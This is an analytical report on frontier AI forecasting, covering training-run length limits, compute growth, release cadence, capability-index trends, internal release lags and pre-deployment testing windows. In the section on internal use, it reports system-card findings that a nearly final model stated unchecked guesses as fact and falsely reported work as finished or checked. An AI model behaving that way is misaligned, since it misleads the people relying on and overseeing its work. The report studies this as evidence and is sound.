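Epoch later replied that the limit holds even if developers don't think about computation per dollar. In its view, they mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing it late. Developers who also want to release early will choose shorter runs than those who care only about computation. Epoch still expected runs to last at most about a year as long as chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

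OpenAI's decisions on GPT-5 fit this account, if Epoch is right that competition made the company settle for less training on a smaller model. But the account also makes the theory harder to test, because runs of three or six months are both compatible with a limit of nine months. Only a run that went well past a year and still produced a leading model would count strongly against the theory, and nobody is known to have tried one.

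The findings about old chips weaken the 2025 estimate less than they weaken the original 3.6-year limit, which depended on chips alone. If developers ignored hardware progress and responded only to algorithms improving 3x a year, the 2025 limit would rise from 8.6 months to 10.9. A more serious objection is that developers may not have to commit to a method at the start. A developer that pretrains for four months and then spends eight on reinforcement learning can choose the latest reinforcement-learning methods when it begins the second stage. Its training would last a year, but it would never be using methods chosen more than eight months earlier. The limit therefore applies better to each stage than to the whole training process.

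### What a limit would do to compute growth

About a third of the growth in training compute comes from longer runs, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates how much growth would slow without it. In Epoch's data, frontier training compute has grown 4.8x a year since 2020. To remove the effect of run length, Epoch took 19 models with known training durations and calculated how much computation the same hardware would have done in exactly one year. That amount grew only 3.2x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.3x to 4.3x.

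The two trends meet in March 2029, with an interval from February 2028 to November 2030. From then on, if no run lasts longer than a year, compute can grow only at the slower rate of 3.2x a year. A 100-fold increase would then take 4.0 years, instead of 2.9 years at about 5x. The difference grows over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that growth of about 5x a year until 2030 would give developers roughly 3,000 times more training compute. Five years of growth at 3.2x would give them about 340 times more.

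These figures assume that developers don't add chips faster to make up for the lost growth. Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, developers did add chips faster, and compute grew about 4.3x a year even though runs didn't get longer. If run lengths stopped growing in 2023, much of the slowdown that Epoch expected after 2027 should already have happened, but developers have largely prevented it by adding more chips. A forecaster who subtracts a third from recent growth to account for the coming limit may therefore be subtracting a contribution from longer runs that recent growth no longer includes.

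If training runs stop getting longer, it will be harder to keep increasing training compute 5x a year. With utilisation unchanged, the total speed of the chips used for training would also have to grow 5x a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The largest training runs would therefore need a larger share of the world's chips every year. That share can still rise somewhat, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, and much of that went to other work, such as serving customers.

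The record for computing capacity in one data centre is growing a little faster than chip sales. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that this record had grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, with an illustrative range of 2.3x to 5.1x. It expected Colossus 2, built by the company behind Grok, to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in July 2026. It expected no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. Two planned sites of about 3.5 million would then bring the record back to its trend around the start of 2028. Epoch reviewed the other sites that could set a record and concluded that growth was unlikely to be faster than this through 2028.

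A developer that needs more computing power than any single site can provide can link several, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it can't keep adding chips indefinitely instead of training for longer, because more chips have to exchange more data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with the technology available when it was written and a three-month limit on training time, runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP can't use their hardware efficiently, because the chips would spend more time moving data than calculating. That threshold is 40 times the estimated compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 5x a year, they would reach the threshold in late 2027. Developers would then have a new reason to train for longer, because a longer run needs fewer chips for the same computation.

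Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the time from planning a project to deploying the model grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes around half a year, building a large data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Investors also tend to wait for the returns on one project before they pay for another that costs ten times as much. Epoch estimates that these delays would push a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030, when the existing trend would have produced it, to around 2035.

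Epoch applied this mainly to a company's whole stock of chips, and thought developers could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another one or two years by moving chips from other work. Its estimate of the delay could also be too high. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, and Epoch AI (2025) later found that even gigawatt-scale data centres can take two years or less.

If chips become the bottleneck, developers may lengthen their runs, since run length is the one factor they can increase without waiting for more chips. Slower progress would also raise the limit, because g would be smaller. If algorithms improved only 2x a year and chips 1.25x, the best length would be 13 months instead of 8.6. But a developer can make this gain only once. Going from three months to 8.6 multiplies compute by 2.9, which is about eight months of growth at 5x a year.

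Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* allows for training runs of two to nine months. With the same chips, a nine-month run would use 4.5 times as much compute as a two-month run. If training compute grows 5x a year, that difference shifts the date at which a given amount of training compute becomes available by about 11 months.

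## How often do frontier models appear, and do faster releases mean faster progress?

Frontier pretraining runs have stayed at about three months, but new models arrive much more often. Epoch AI publishes release dates alongside scores on its capabilities index (the ECI), which give four very different intervals between releases for roughly the same year, depending on which models are counted. The last row of this table adds GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026.

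| What the count includes | Period | New releases | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model Epoch scored, all developers pooled | 7 August 2025 to 13 August 2026 | about 75 | 5 days |
| Models from any developer that set a new ECI record | 7 August 2025 to 9 June 2026 | 7 | 44 days |
| OpenAI's numbered releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | 7 August 2025 to 9 July 2026 | 6 | 56 days |
| OpenAI's major generations, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2025 to 3 September 2026 | 1 | 392 days |

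The five-day figure is a poor guide to how often frontier models appear. It includes small, cheap models and models from companies well behind the leaders. It also counts four releases on 9 July 2026 alone, which were Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the ECI record on 9 June. By 13 August, developers had released at least 20 more models that Epoch scored, about one every three days, and none scored higher.

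### Why pooling shortens the interval

If five developers each release a model every 60 days, together they release 5/60 of a model per day, or one every 12 days. When developers have different intervals, their rates add:

1/N_pooled = 1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + 1/N₃ + …

If a sixth developer released models at the same pace as the other five, the pooled interval between releases would fall to 10 days, even though no developer had sped up. The pooled interval can therefore keep falling for years just because more companies are building models.

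Real counts show the same effect. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted flagship models from five developers between the start of 2023 and June 2026. Anthropic had 13, OpenAI 11, Google 8, Meta 7 and DeepSeek 5. Anthropic averaged one release every 98 days and DeepSeek one every 255. Together, the five averaged one every 29 days, more than three times as often as Anthropic alone.

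Releases also cluster, so the mean and median gaps between them can differ widely. If all five imaginary developers released on the same day every 60 days, the mean gap would still be 12 days but the median would be zero. A less extreme cluster occurred in July 2026, when xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Moonshot and Thinking Machines released a total of eight models in nine days.

### What the published counts measure

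Most of the widely quoted figures pool releases from different developers. The investment firm ARK put the median gap between releases at 37.5 days in 2023 and 11 days in early 2026. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted flagship models from seven developers and found mean gaps of 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. A median and a mean shouldn't be compared directly, but both fell by more than two-thirds.

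A broader list gives shorter gaps with a similar trend. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) reports a release every 17.4 days in 2023, every 6.6 days in 2024 and every 4.3 days in 2025. Keenable generates its reports automatically and doesn't check them. The data come from the Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker, which lists 223 public models from ten developers since 2018. OpenAI accounts for 63 of them, so the total depends heavily on how OpenAI divides up its products.

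Release counts are much higher when they include every variant. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* lists 32 OpenAI releases in 180 days in late 2026, a rate of about 65 a year. Its recent entries also include GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, which doesn't belong on a list of frontier models. SwiftAlerts, which counts only flagships and major versions, lists five OpenAI releases in the year to June 2026. The two trackers cover different periods, but that doesn't explain a 13-fold gap.

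Segreto extended the pooled trend to one release a day by around 2029, then compounded a small capability gain for each release. His fastest scenario gives 6.2-fold growth, or about fourfold with a ceiling on capability, though he expects slower growth that levels off. The gain per release is the weak point, because if developers reach a daily pace by splitting their work into smaller updates, each update will contribute less. Multiplying last year's gain per release by next year's number of releases would then overstate progress.

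Capabilities can rise even when the release rate is flat. Tunguz found in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* that developers were releasing about two models every three days, a rate that had barely changed since November 2025. Over the same period, the best models became two-thirds smarter by his measure. Jumps of at least three index points at the frontier came about every three and a half months.

Counting only record-setting models excludes most minor releases. Epoch AI did this in July 2026 and found that 17 models had led the ECI since GPT-4, with a median lead of about seven weeks. GPT-4 led the longest, at 352 days, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 98 days. A new model takes the lead if its best-estimate score exceeds every earlier model's by any amount. Epoch says that requiring a statistically significant difference would make several of the leads moderately longer.

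The order at the top can also change retroactively, because Epoch refits the whole index as it adds benchmarks and models. In the July data, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. Neither model had changed by September, but in that month's data Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7, which means it had taken the lead when it was released in June.

Keenable also reports the gaps between leading models on a different index, temperature2, averaged over the latest five. That average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. The same calculation on Epoch's September data gives 58, 48 and 41 days. So in the first half of 2026, records became less frequent on temperature2 but more frequent on Epoch's index. Epoch's count deserves more weight because Epoch documents its method, data and uncertainty much more fully, but the "seven weeks" figure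 applies to one index, not to frontier models in general.

### Gain per release

The pace of releases and the pace of progress are connected by a simple relation:

rate of progress = gain per release ÷ release interval

If developers release twice as often and each release improves half as much, the rate of progress stays the same. Calculating that rate requires a gain and an interval for the same kind of release. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's models gained 17 ECI points in one generation of 392 days, or about 2.4 points in each of seven numbered releases 56 days apart. Both calculations give about 16 points a year. Dividing the 17-point gain by the 56-day interval would wrongly give 111 points a year.

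The last two GPT generations work out as follows.

| Generation | Days | ECI gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 | 125.8 to 150.0, or 24.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 392 | 150 to 167, or 17 | 15.8 |

The interval between releases shrank by a factor of 2.2, but the rate of progress rose by a factor of only 1.6 because the second gain in capability was smaller. Anyone who looked only at the release dates would have overestimated the speed-up.

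Even the figure of 1.6 has little support. GPT-5's score is 150 by definition, but GPT-4's is uncertain because few of today's benchmarks suit a model that old. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 in September was 120.8 to 130.1, which puts the first rate between 8.3 and 12.2 points a year. GPT-4's score also changes when Epoch refits the index. Globaia, a website that displays the index, listed GPT-4 at 122 in November 2026, which would make the first rate 11.7.

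OpenAI also decided where each generation began. If it had given the name GPT-5 to the model it released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which scored 137.6, the two rates would have been about 6 and 19 points a year instead of 10 and 16. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took 1,020 days, but its rate can't be calculated because the public ECI has no score for GPT-3. Epoch AI compared the two older steps using benchmarks that mattered at the time of each model. It found dramatic improvements in both cases but no single objective scale for comparing them.

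The biggest problem is that two intervals can't show when the change in speed happened. A reader of the table could easily conclude that progress sped up after GPT-5. Epoch's list of record-setting models shows otherwise:

| Period | New records | Average interval | Average gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus (March 2023 to February 2024) | 1 | 352 days | 0.3 | 0.3 |
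| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (to June 2024) | 3 | 37 days | 1.2 | 11.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 (to December 2024) | 2 | 90 days | 6.3 | 25.7 |
| o1 to GPT-5 (to August 2025) | 4 | 58 days | 1.8 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (to June 2026) | 7 | 44 days | 1.8 | 14.9 |

Progress was fastest in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. New records were then more than twice as far apart in time as in the spring, but they raised the top score by much more. Progress averaged almost 18 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, slightly faster than from GPT-5 to Astra. The average for the GPT-4 generation is low mostly because the top score on the index hardly rose in its first year.

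Whether the last two rows support the opposite view depends on where the fourth period starts. As the periods are divided here, the interval between records fell by a quarter, the gain per record held steady and progress sped up. If the fourth period starts one record earlier, with o1-mini in September 2024, its average interval is 66 days, its average gain is 2.7 points and its rate of progress is 14.8 points a year. The interval and the gain per record then both shrink by a third, and the rate of progress doesn't change. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also describes recent steps as faster but smaller.

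### Testing for acceleration without being misled by the release pace

In one earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted a trend line with a single bend to record scores on the index from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, with progress of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The 90% intervals for these rates, 6 to 11 and 13 to 18, don't overlap, so the speed-up is fairly secure. Its date is less certain, with an interval running from March 2023 to August 2024.

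That fit used 17 record-setting models as its data points, so a period with many releases has more influence on the curve than a quiet one. More frequent releases can then look like faster progress even if capability is rising at the same speed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dealt with this by preparing the data in four ways and checking whether the answer changed:

- One point for each model that beat all earlier models when it came out.
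- One point for each main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, leaving out minor variants.
- One point for each day, equal to the best score available that day.
- One point for each day, on a straight line drawn from each record to the next.

Suppose the record is 130 on day 0 and 132 on day 60. The third method gives 130 for every day until day 60, and the fourth gives 131 on day 30. If the developer also releases a halfway version on day 30 that scores 131, the first method gains a data point and the third rises a month earlier. The fourth doesn't change, so splitting one step into two can't make progress look faster on that method, as long as the halfway version falls on the line between the two records.

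Drawing a line between releases assumes that capability rose smoothly between them. Nobody outside the company could have drawn the line on day 30, because its slope depends on a model released on day 60.

Epoch then fitted eight curves to each dataset, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the two methods with one point per release, it also calculated errors day by day, so that periods with many releases wouldn't count for more in the scoring.

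It did this for four measures of capability. Progress sped up on three of them: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index Epoch built from mathematics benchmarks. For these three, the most accurate forecasts used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study doesn't establish the exact shape of the trend. The main conclusions were the same under all four ways of preparing the data, which is good evidence that the release pace didn't create the acceleration.

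The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools. Epoch suggests this is because developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task, but WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect most changes. The three measures on which progress did speed up lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Progress on work that is harder to grade may not have sped up as much.

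Interpolation also can't remove luck in the scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how benchmarks influence developers and their customers. In the simulation, an evaluator retests every model each round and publishes its best result so far. Measurement error makes some results too high and others too low, but a published score can only go up. A record across all developers works in much the same way. If five models are equally capable and each score has an independent error of 1.5 points (about what Epoch's intervals imply for recent leaders), the highest score will on average be 1.7 points too high, which is nearly as large as the average margin by which new records have beaten old ones since GPT-5.

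This matters much less for the trend. Having 20 equally capable models instead of five would raise the highest score by only about one point, and only once rather than every year. So luck can easily determine which company holds the record this month, but it can't explain a rise of 14 points a year.

Epoch estimates from data up to September 2026 that reasoning models gain 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The trend for reasoning models has been linear since September 2024, even though the pooled count of releases kept rising. Extended to 3 September 2026, the line predicts a record of 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8, which includes Astra's score of 167. A forecaster could have predicted that score quite well from the date alone, without knowing OpenAI's schedule.

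### Is a faster pace a sign that AI is building AI?

On 19 June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, argued that release pace could show whether AI has begun to improve itself. He reasoned that if AI helps even a little to build its successors, the companies that benefit should release models and products more and more often. Mollick thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at other developers, including some that had seemed to be catching up in 2025.

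SwiftAlerts counted flagship model releases to test this claim. In the year to June 2026, it counted six from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, four from Google, two from DeepSeek and none from Meta. By its figures, Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled since 2023 and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while Google's was flat until a burst in spring 2026. The proposed explanation is that Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code to write software for training and testing the next Claude, and OpenAI's do the same with Codex. Each model then shortens the work on the next one, although no model changes its own weights.

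The count is too small to be strong evidence of a faster pace. Tripling to six a year means going from about two releases to six. If eight releases fell at random into two years, six or more would land in the second year about 14% of the time. Releases are more evenly spaced than random events, so the evidence is somewhat stronger, but a single judgement about what counts as a frontier release can still change the result. SwiftAlerts says it leaves out point releases, yet its list includes GPT-5.5 and runs up to Claude Opus 4.8. It also says Meta had released no frontier model since April 2025, but Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 with a score of 152.6, higher than GPT-5's.

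More money and staff could also shorten the interval between releases, even if each model takes just as long to produce. Suppose a developer has three teams, each of which takes 180 days to produce a model. If their starts are evenly staggered, the developer releases a model every 60 days. If it adds three more teams and buys them enough chips, the interval falls to 30 days, although each model still takes 180. AI tools that cut each team's time to 90 days would also reduce the interval to 30. Release dates alone can't distinguish these cases. The time spent on each model could, but developers rarely publish it.

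SwiftAlerts also points to more efficient software and to prominent researchers moving to OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026. Neither supports its argument much, because other developers can use the same published software, and researchers who arrived in June can't have sped up the previous year's releases. If such hires matter, they support the explanation that these companies simply have more talent.

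Competition gives developers another reason to release sooner. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reported that in March 2026 four companies' best models were within 25 points of each other on Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points, which means voters would prefer its model about 53% of the time. With leads that small, a company that waits three months to combine several improvements may spend most of that time behind. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own index, observed in July that one or two developers at a time had held the frontier for most of the period since late 2022, but that four more had come within single digits of first place since early June.

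A company that releases a model sooner will usually have made less progress since its last one, so competition should produce smaller steps. For example, GPT-5.1 came out 98 days after GPT-5 and scored 149.6, no better than its predecessor. Naming also affects how many releases are counted, since a company can call an update 5.1, or give it no new number and keep it out of most counts. OpenAI has already replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

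Anthropic's Opus models fit Mollick's argument better. From Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.5 in November, Anthropic released a new Opus every 93 days on average, and their ECI scores rose by 13.6 points a year. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 in July 2026, the average interval was 61 days and the rate was 17.5 points a year. The gain per release fell, but by less than the interval did, so yearly progress was faster when releases were more frequent. But each score is uncertain by two or three points, so the difference between the two rates could be noise.

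If AI tools were giving OpenAI and Anthropic a growing advantage, their models should also be improving faster than everyone else's. Epoch's September data allow a rough check of this for the eight and a half months to mid-August. The table gives each developer's highest ECI score at the start and end of that period, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Developer | Best by 30 November 2025 | Best by 13 August 2026 | Gain |
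|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 133.0 | 155.2 | 22.1 |
| Anthropic | 150.0 | 162.5 | 12.5 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 156.4 | 11.7 |
| OpenAI | 150.3 | 161.7 | 11.4 |
| Moonshot | 146.1 | 157.3 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek | 145.0 | 155.2 | 10.2 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 156.2 | 9.2 |
| Google | 153.1 | 157.1 | 4.1 |

Only Google clearly fell behind, and most of its later releases in the data are from its smaller Flash line. Alibaba and Moonshot gained about as much as OpenAI did. Catching up may be easier than leading, so equal gains don't prove that the leaders get no help from their own models. Three weeks after the table ends, OpenAI's Astra scored 167, well above every score in the table. But up to August, the two companies that had sped up their releases were not improving much faster than most of the companies that, according to Mollick, had not sped up.

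## How long do developers keep a finished model before releasing it?

That comparison uses only scores from released models. A developer's own staff usually have a new model before its release, and the documented gaps range from a few weeks to about ten months. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from measuring the gap from different starting events.

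The table below lists the best-documented cases. The dates for Claude Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The counts for GPT-4 and o1 come from Buck, who writes for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining ends, around August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | about 7 months | Buck |
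| o1 | OpenAI has the underlying work, by November 2023 | Release of o1-preview, September 2024 | about 10 months | Buck |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, early 2024 | Release, June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months | Remark by Dario Amodei |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff first use an early version, 24 February 2026 | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 42 days | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI rolls it out to staff | Launch, 3 September 2026 | "weeks" | OpenAI |

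The ten-month figure for o1 starts at a much earlier stage of development than the seven-month figure for GPT-4. Buck counts from November 2023, when OpenAI already had the research behind o1, reportedly called "Q*". The ten months therefore measure how long OpenAI kept a discovery to itself, and it probably had the finished o1 for much less time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lag is the hardest to determine. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago", or roughly between January and April 2024. But Anthropic released one model called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an improved one under the same name in October, and he didn't specify which he meant. The lag is two to five months if he meant the first and six to nine if he meant the second. If he meant that training started twelve months earlier and finished nine months earlier, only the shorter figure in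 each range applies. He also didn't say whether "training" included post-training. The lag could therefore be much shorter than GPT-4's, or longer.

Anthropic staff received an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 42 days before its release. Anthropic was still working on the model then, so the lag from the end of training must be shorter than 42 days. GPT-4's seven months include all of its post-training. The closest match for the 42 days is the six months for which GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI. That comparison is still imperfect, because GPT-4 then went on sale, while Mythos Preview went only to selected partners.

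### What fills the time

After pretraining, a developer still has to post-train the model, test it, secure it and find enough chips to serve it, often all at once.

Internal use also tests the model. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could replace the company's researchers. The automated research tasks it had once relied on were little help, because the model beat the highest human thresholds on all but one of them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the most important evidence was the experience of staff who had used the model for their daily work. In a sample of 886 uses of a nearly final version, the company found 41 cases in which the model stated an unchecked guess as fact and 16 in which it wrongly reported work as finished or checked. A shorter period of internal use would have given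 Anthropic less of this evidence.

Security work also takes time, and some of it has to be done before staff get access. OpenAI judged that Astra could find unknown software flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step, so it isolated the model more strictly during development and encrypted its checkpoints.

The effect of serving capacity is harder for outsiders to see. Axios reported that OpenAI offered Astra to a limited set of organisations first, which would ease the load on its chips as well as limit misuse. A developer can also release a model at a high price instead of waiting for more chips. Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, launched at twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models, though Anthropic may have chosen that price because customers would pay it.

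A developer may release a finished model sooner if it expects a rival to launch soon, or keep it longer if it has a comfortable lead.

### Shorter access for outside testers

Outside tests can also help date a model. If METR received a version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, OpenAI must have had it by then, even if it never published when staff first used it. OpenAI therefore had a testable version for at least the time between that date and the release.

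The dates below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so it could contain errors, but it quotes the developers' and testers' own documents.

| Model | First dated access or test | Release | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | about 70 |
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 |
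| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 |

For GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch. The big drop in the table comes between May and September 2024, with no steady decline after that. Anthropic's three figures, all between 7 and 12 days, are lower than OpenAI's last two, which are 28 and 21 days.

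Part of the drop may come from comparing different kinds of testing. GPT-4o's testers saw several versions during training, whereas METR received o1-preview shortly before launch. The list also leaves out every model whose developer and testers gave no dates. Still, some testers had very little time. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

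Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Of the models in the table that were released after GPT-4o, only GPT-5 had that much time between first outside access and release, and METR's work on it took three weeks.

Testing can be shorter without being worse if each model is a smaller step from the last. OpenAI's numbered releases have recently been about 56 days apart. If the company held each one for seven months, it would have almost four finished models waiting at any time. But a larger step can still need much more time than the usual schedule allows, as happened in spring 2026.

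### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model's hacking skills could help attackers as well as defenders. In internal tests, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it gave access to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing.

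Anthropic states that its decision not to offer general access did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also concluded that the overall risk of catastrophe remained low. A forecaster who had read the policy and correctly predicted the results of the risk assessment could still have expected an ordinary release.

Anthropic released a similar model, Fable 5, for general use on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. It had made broader access depend on building good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Its filters send certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so some harmless requests would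 also go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it focused on making the filters robust and broad so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and would make them more precise later.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to trusted partners on the same day with some safeguards removed. Mythos 5 is a new model and slightly more capable than Mythos Preview, so Fable 5 is not just Mythos Preview with filters added. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, Mythos 5 scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview, though the 95% intervals overlap heavily. Neither score is comparable with Epoch's public figures.

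Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview 105 days before Fable 5 was released. That is how long the public waited for a model about as capable as one the staff already had. It is not the internal lag of either model, because Mythos Preview never reached general availability, and Fable 5's lag has to be counted from the end of Mythos 5's training or from when staff first used Mythos 5.

Even that applies only to tasks the filters allow. On cybersecurity, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, and it is far worse than Mythos 5 at writing software exploits. So on 9 June the wait ended for Mythos Preview's general abilities but not for its most dangerous ones.

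General availability can also be temporary. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US government export-control directive and said it was working to restore access. This is weak evidence, because Bike4Mind is a third party that keeps a copy of the system card. If this account is right, ordinary customers had Fable 5 for only three days before the suspension.

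The safety work on Astra also delayed its development in summer 2026, but a delay doesn't always lengthen the internal lag, which is the time from first staff use to release. If a developer pauses training for three weeks before staff get the model, both first staff use and release move back by three weeks, so the lag doesn't change.

### Do the best models stay inside?

Buck estimates that working at a frontier AI company gives a researcher about as much useful information as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The estimate covers all information that would help make AI go well, including how companies train their models to behave safely and how staff respond to problems, so it does not measure how long developers wait to release finished models.

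He thinks insiders now have little advantage on new models because competition makes companies release them soon after training and testing. OpenAI could keep GPT-4 unreleased for seven months because its rivals were further behind. Employees also have early access only to their own company's models, and DeepSeek's V3 surprised staff at American developers as much as it surprised outsiders.

In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) expected developers to have a stronger incentive to hold models back as the models get better at AI research. If a model can do the work of engineers and researchers, selling access gives rivals the same help, so its developer may gain more by keeping it. They point to a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and offers only to its staff. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it also had a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International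 Mathematical Olympiad, which it didn't plan to release for months.

Buck and the other side both expect a developer to release less if its own models speed up its research enough to put it solidly ahead. They disagree mostly about whether any company will get that far ahead, and how soon. The median lead on Epoch's index is only about seven weeks, so if a developer had kept a record-setting model for seven months, a rival would usually have released a better one first.

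Most of the dated cases since 2024 fit Buck's view. OpenAI kept Astra internal for "weeks". Anthropic described Mythos Preview in detail six weeks after staff first used it, but didn't let the public use it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes weeks or months of internal use before a possible release as normal for frontier companies. The minimum lags from outside tests are consistent with a few weeks, but the actual lags could be longer.

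These cases also include only models that companies chose to disclose. A model that a developer used for a year and never mentioned would be missing, so the public record will make lags look shorter than they are, and nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

Mythos Preview fits Delaney and Acharya's view better on who can use a model than on who knows about it. Anthropic kept the model, its most capable, out of general use for months. But its stated reason was the danger of misuse, not an advantage over rivals, and it shared the model with outside defenders. Delaney and Acharya had suggested using the period before public release this way, so that security firms could fix flaws before attackers found them.

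Fable 5 is better evidence for the argument about incentives. It also has filters for attempts to copy its abilities into another model and for work on frontier language models, such as building pretraining software or designing AI chips. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 for research and engineering before its release, while customers who ask Fable 5 for help with restricted parts of that work get a response from Opus 4.8 or a refusal. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up developers who may have weaker safeguards, but the restrictions also keep rivals from using some abilities that could help them catch up.

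Competition seems to be keeping the lag between finishing a model and releasing it short for general-purpose abilities, but not for hacking or building frontier models. A release date can't show this difference, because the public and internal versions may have the same underlying model.

### From a lag to a capability gap

A lag in months doesn't show how far ahead the internal model is. If capability rises at a steady rate r, in ECI points a year, and the developer releases each model after a lag of L years, the average gap between its internal and public models is:

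gap = r × L

At 15 points of progress a year, a two-month lag puts a developer's internal model 2.5 points ahead of its released one. At roughly 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, the internal model could handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the released model could. If progress doubled to 30 points a year, the same lag would produce a 5-point gap, and the developer would have to cut the lag to one month to keep the gap at 2.5 points.

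Models improve in steps, so the gap between a developer's best finished model and its best released one can be quite different from the average at any moment. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months, each 5 points better than the last, and holds each for two months before release. The gap is 5 points for two months and zero for the next two, so it averages 2.5. To estimate how good today's unreleased model is, a forecaster needs to know the size of the latest step as well as the lag.

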